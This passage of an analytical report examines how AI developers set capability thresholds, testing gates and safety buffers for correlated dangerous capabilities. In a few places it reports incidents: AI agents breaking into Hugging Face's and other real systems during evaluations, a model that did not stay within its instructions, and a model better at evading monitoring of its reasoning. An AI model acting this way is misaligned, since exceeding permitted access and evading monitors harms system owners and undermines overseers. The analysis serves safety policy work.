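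OpenAI's four weeks also understate the work involved, because the company already had cyber safeguards and had been adding to them with every launch since February. Even so, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

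The threshold accounted for only part of the delay. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because of both the incident and the early evidence about Astra, so the time spent on each cannot be separated.

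Seven months between crossings is long compared with these delays, but the 11 weeks between Critical in cyber and High in self-improvement left less margin. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in that time OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay reliably within its instructions, and paused training of its most capable systems. But the two thresholds call for some of the same protections, since a model that can attack computers and a model that can do AI research both need isolation and close monitoring in case they act without permission. OpenAI could therefore reuse part of what it had built for cyber, which makes two such crossings close together easier to handle than two that need entirely separate safeguards.

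Testing is harder to share between domains. For Astra's biology ratings alone, OpenAI reported eight current tests and two that it was retiring. It also used a version of the model without refusal training for the most dangerous skills. Its cyber assessment needed experts to attack real software. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added five self-improvement tests and brought in several outside groups. Some of these groups, including AISI, SecureBio and Irregular, also test other companies' models. If the leading companies reach similar levels within two months of each other, the same few outside specialists may have to examine several models at once.

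OpenAI's staffing figures show the pressure on safety teams but not its cause. The working time OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment research rose 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and researchers moving from other work. Growth accelerated after the Hugging Face incident. The figures do not separate evaluation from other safety research, or one domain from another.

A large step between models can add to a developer's safety work even when the new model crosses no new threshold. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview differed more from its predecessor than earlier releases had from theirs. It therefore gave less weight to older models' good record when assessing whether this one might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did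 not think these errors posed significant risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but it thought that standard of work would not be good enough for much more capable models, and concluded that it had to speed up its work on safeguards.

Restricting access can give defenders more time, but perhaps not much. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put models with cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's on general sale two weeks after limiting that model to approved security teams. The article overstates what ordinary customers can do, because OpenAI planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to a small approved group. For all other customers, OpenAI relies on refusals and monitoring to prevent misuse. thezvi notes that OpenAI had to adjust the refusals after finding that resistance to jailbreaks had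 weakened, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore crossed the self-improvement threshold while weakening one of the safeguards that the threshold calls for.

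## How to design threshold rules for correlated capabilities

No developer can run laboratory trials and expert-led attacks on every model it trains, so a threshold policy needs a rule for choosing which models get full testing. Any such rule rests on an assumption about how capabilities are correlated. If general capability predicts danger well, weak models can skip the expensive tests; otherwise, every domain needs its own test. If models that are unexpectedly capable in one domain tend to be unexpectedly capable in others, crossing a threshold in one domain is a reason to test the others immediately.

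### A general gate

METR's template, written for developers whose models are behind the frontier, uses general capability as a gate. A model can skip the full evaluation if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set level on every one of several general benchmarks, such as MMLU for knowledge and HumanEval for coding. These levels make up the general capability threshold, which the developer sets below the best models of early 2024.
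- It scores below a "pre-hazard threshold" on cheap tests in each dangerous domain. The developer sets these levels well below the scores of human experts and leading models.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the scores blank but gives reference points. On BioLP-Bench, one of its example biology tests, experts average 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33% and GPT-4o scores 20%, so a cautious developer might choose 15%.

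If a model fails any one condition, the developer must evaluate it for all the dangers the policy covers. It must then repeat the evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Which limit comes first depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as an example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months and the compute limit would come first.

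The template also requires the developer to argue, before training a leading model further, that the next round will not cross any threshold for which it lacks safeguards. A third party must approve the argument. The developer must halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities.

METR's gate relies on general capability less than its name suggests, because the pre-hazard tests cover each domain separately. The gate relies on it most in the option to compare a model's general capabilities with those of a model already evaluated.

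### A model that the gate misses

Suppose a developer used only the general part of the gate and ran full tests only on models with an ECI of 150 or more. Its capability threshold for cyberattack corresponds to a cyber ability of 156 on the same scale. Elm, a fictional model, has an ECI of 148, but its training included many hacking exercises and its cyber ability is 157, a residual of +9. The developer would not run the full tests on Elm, even though Elm is already past the cyberattack threshold.

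Suppose that models' cyber ability varies around their general capability with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 55 of every 1,000 models with an ECI of 148 would then be past the threshold. The developer could catch them by lowering the general gate or by adding a cheap cyber test, assumed here to have a standard error of 3 points. The table shows the results of each rule for those 1,000 models. A false alarm is a full evaluation of a model that is below the threshold.

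| Rule | Full evaluations | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General gate at 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General gate at 144 | 1,000 | 55 | 945 |
| Gate at 150, plus full testing if the cyber test reads above 155 | 115 | 45 | 70 |
| Gate at 150, plus full testing if the cyber test reads above 152 | 246 | 53 | 193 |

The screening test would flag Elm 95% of the time with a trigger at 152 and 75% of the time at 155. With the lower trigger, the developer would get between three and four false alarms for each dangerous model it catches. Lowering the general gate instead would catch two more models but require 754 more full evaluations.

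The cheap test adds less when residuals are small. If their standard deviation were 2.5 points instead of 5, fewer than one in 1,000 models with an ECI of 148 would be past the threshold, and the general gate alone would be nearly good enough. Nobody has published the standard deviation of these residuals for dangerous capabilities. The cheap test also needs good elicitation. If poor prompting lowered Elm's reading by six points, the chance of a flag at 152 would fall from 95% to 37%.

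### Training compute as a gate

Governments have used a cruder threshold based on training compute. Schuett and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that a US executive order, since rescinded, set requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it more easily than a test score.

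A compute threshold depends on two correlations, one between compute and general capability and the other between general capability and danger. The first changes as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, an ability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, far below the EU's threshold. The correlation between general capability and danger does not hold for specialised biological models.

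Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts about compute thresholds in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable (an average of 1.20). They agreed less strongly that compute should be used to choose models for closer scrutiny (0.68), and private-sector respondents slightly disagreed (−0.17). In a parallel public consultation, one participant warned that a low threshold would subject too many models to scrutiny and a high one would have no practical effect.

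These objections are weaker if a compute threshold is used only to add scrutiny, never to exempt a model from it. The rules could still require a developer to run cheap domain tests on a model below the threshold.

### Separate thresholds and joint triggers

A rule with a separate threshold and test for each domain does not depend on correlation, and it would catch Elm. The experts in the survey favoured different thresholds for different capabilities (1.06). But the developer has to test every new model in every domain, and the rule covers only dangers that someone has already identified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 10% for a process to find new kinds of risk.

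A joint trigger uses one result to decide what else to test. Under METR's template, a model that fails a cheap cyber test must also undergo full biology and AI research tests. The benefit depends on how strongly surprises correlate. In the earlier example of five thresholds, a confirmed cyber crossing raised the chance of a biology crossing from 20% to 56% at a correlation of 0.7. At a correlation of 0.3, it would raise the chance to 33%, which still seems high enough to justify running the biology tests earlier.

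Joint triggers also increase the number of full evaluations that each false alarm causes. Suppose Elm's developer adds similar screening tests for biology and AI research. If residuals in the three domains are independent, 57% of models with an ECI of 148 would set off at least one test at the 152 trigger, and each of those models would need three full evaluations. The developer could run fewer full evaluations if each screening test prompted full testing only in its own domain and the joint trigger were reserved for confirmed crossings.

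Some company rules contain partial joint triggers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours counted as below both of the company's AI research thresholds. Once a model could do them, Anthropic had to begin testing for the full threshold and for any additional risks. When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to check that it did not need ASL-4, in case it had crossed two thresholds at once.

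OpenAI's policy links cyber capability and misalignment through safeguards instead of tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, points out that cyber is the only category in which crossing a threshold also requires protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

### What the current rules rely on

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has moved from numerical triggers towards judgement. Its 2025 policy required comprehensive testing only for models that were "notably more capable" than the last one tested. That meant either a gain on automated tests in risk-relevant domains equivalent to four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Elm might have triggered comprehensive testing because the automated tests covered risk-relevant domains, although cyber was then only under ongoing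 assessment and had no formal threshold.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains no such number. Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. If it based that judgement on general capability, the analysis of a model like Elm could wait until the next report. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and none is specifically about cyberattacks.

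Anthropic includes general progress in how it defines the threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if aggregate AI capabilities improved at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation was plausibly a major cause. Anthropic is concerned that automated AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly.

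Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Its estimates of the speed-up around Claude Mythos Preview fell on either side of a doubling, depending on the dividing point it chose. Even with a clear estimate, the company would still have to work out how much of the increase came from automation. It says that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

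A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", so an outside review is compulsory if Anthropic has heavily redacted the risk report. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls the threshold a very high bar in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks its three categories separately. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open up unprecedented ones. General capability plays the clearest part in the self-improvement category. Stelling and colleagues report that one threshold in this category is met when a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. This threshold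 is a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's is twofold, but the two companies measure from different baselines.

OpenAI based its August 2026 statement about Astra's cyber skills on expert judgement as well as test results. Later that month, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

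#### Google DeepMind and the EU

Google DeepMind's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments center on early-warning tests, supplemented by a broader analysis of each model's capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework had only one critical capability level in most domains. In April 2026, the company added a new type of level, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some of those domains.

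In the EU, general capability matters most in deciding which models the strictest rules cover, which depends partly on a compute threshold. Developers of those models can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

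### Buffers sized to releases

A safety buffer has to be larger than the capability gain a single release can bring. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of six times effective compute, but the October 2024 version dropped it because the company thought the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure. Anthropic also admitted that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests designed to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might be needed later.

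A developer can make a rough estimate from its own past releases. Using the forecast errors from the one-factor model, g for general capability and u for a single domain, the buffer for that domain is

buffer = expected gain + z√(Var(g) + Var(u))

where z sets the level of confidence. Suppose a release gains 5 ECI points on average, and the forecast errors have standard deviations of 2 points for general capability and 3 for the domain. The square root is then 3.6. For a 95% chance that the gain stays within the buffer, z is 1.64 and the buffer is 10.9 points, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year.

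A developer monitoring five domains may want a 95% chance that all five stay within their buffers. If surprises are independent across domains, each buffer has to be 13.4 points, or more than eleven months of progress. If surprises are perfectly correlated, 10.9 points is enough. Correlation reduces the buffer needed for the same overall confidence, but a release that exceeds one buffer is then likely to exceed several.

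Developers who test more often can use smaller buffers, which produce fewer needless warnings. If Elm's developer tested an unfinished version halfway between releases, and gains and surprises were spread evenly over the two halves, the buffer for one domain would shrink from 10.9 points to 6.7. But an unfinished model's capabilities can be harder to elicit, so a low score halfway through training is weaker evidence of safety.

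### Safeguards before a crossing

A buffer helps only if the developer uses the extra time to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI began tightening its security while Astra was still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI took these steps before it had finished assessing the model. Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and as part of its normal development.

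When its AI research threshold became hard to apply, Anthropic promised, at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It is much easier to tell whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 than whether it could do a junior researcher's job, which is the test for the AI research threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out required increasingly subjective judgements.

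Using a high general capability score to trigger extra precautions is safer than using a low score to exempt a model from testing. If the score is misleading, the trigger may lead the developer to file an unnecessary report, but the exemption can leave a dangerous model unexamined.

Correlation also affects which safeguards to prepare first. Securing a model's weights helps against every danger, while a filter for questions about pathogens helps against only one. METR's template requires security against most cybercriminals for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and security against the best-resourced state attackers for models that could automate AI research. A developer that expects its models to cross both thresholds could build only the stronger protection. An unexpectedly high general score would be a reason to strengthen weight security. Filters also block legitimate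 research, so a developer would need evidence about a specific domain to justify adding them there.

Competition could weaken these plans. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the companies to judge their safeguards relative to those of competitors. If leading developers reach similar capability levels within months of each other, these clauses are likely to matter most when models are close to several thresholds. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits the company to delaying highly capable models, if necessary, when the company has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

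### Evidence with different sources of error

Precautions last longer than necessary if developers cannot find out whether a model has really crossed a threshold. More benchmarks with the same faults would add little to the effective number of tests, so developers need evidence with different sources of error.

Uplift trials measure what people achieve with a model, so answer cues and familiar question formats matter much less. But the trials are slow, and experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave only moderate support to basing thresholds on them (0.61, compared with 1.05 for threat models).

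A developer could run an uplift trial occasionally and use cheap domain tests to decide when to repeat it. Suppose a trial finds no uplift from one model, and its successor scores the same on biology tests but higher on general capability. The old trial would still be useful evidence. If the successor scored much higher in biology, the developer would need a new trial even if the model's general capability had not changed.

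Expert testers can investigate weaknesses that no benchmark covers. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations examine Astra before its release. But experts are scarce, and their conclusions are harder to compare across models than benchmark scores are.

Incidents show how models behave in conditions that test designers did not anticipate. The Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. No capture-the-flag score could have established that. But incident data arrive late, and a lack of incidents may only mean that nobody has noticed them. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' plans to monitor released models for new risks, and nine scored 10% or less.

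### Removing one capability

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data deliberately breaks the correlation that a general gate relies on. A filtered model with a high general score would still trigger the full biology tests and would probably fail most of them. These false alarms would be worth having because a filtered model can recover some of what it lacks from a search tool or further training. A rule that excused filtered models from biology tests would need evidence about how much they can recover in each of these ways.

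Removing training data could also keep a developer from crossing several thresholds at once. A developer that expects to cross its biology and cyber thresholds in the same release could filter out the biology data, which is easier to separate from the rest of the training data than the material that teaches hacking, and concentrate on cyber safeguards. It would have to decide before pre-training, probably long before any test showed that it would cross both thresholds together.

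### Vague thresholds and false precision

Buffers, lead times and the distances between thresholds can be calculated only if a policy contains numbers, and few do. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that eight of twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating how often they would test their models. Anthropic got full marks for combining a time limit with a compute limit, but that score was for its 2025 policy. The scores cover only companies' written frameworks, so actual practice may be better or worse.

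Some of this vagueness is deliberate. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The surveyed experts gave only mild support to the statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative, with an average score of 0.62 and 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. They agreed more strongly, with an average of 1.20, with the concern that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

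These are good reasons not to let a single score decide whether a model is safe, but weaker reasons not to use one to decide when to test. If Elm's developer sets its cyber trigger at 152 when 154 would have been better, it runs some unnecessary evaluations, but experts still make the final judgement. A published number also lets outsiders see when a company has relaxed its rule. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Because tests change, METR's template has the developer publish its scores and record and justify every revision.

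A more practical objection is the effort that frequent testing takes. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams concentrate on frequent evaluations instead of better ones, and it once missed the deadline by three days while improving its elicitation. It changed the interval to six months. But those were comprehensive assessments. Quicker domain tests could run more often and determine when the comprehensive ones are needed, as in Elm's case.

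More levels could also help. OpenAI's original framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the 2025 version kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post, concedes that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every decent model would be at least Medium, but argues that they gave people a scale for comparing models. This would be particularly useful when capabilities are correlated. If a model moved from Low to Medium in three categories at once, it would cross no threshold that requires safeguards, but outsiders would see that several of those thresholds might later be crossed close together.
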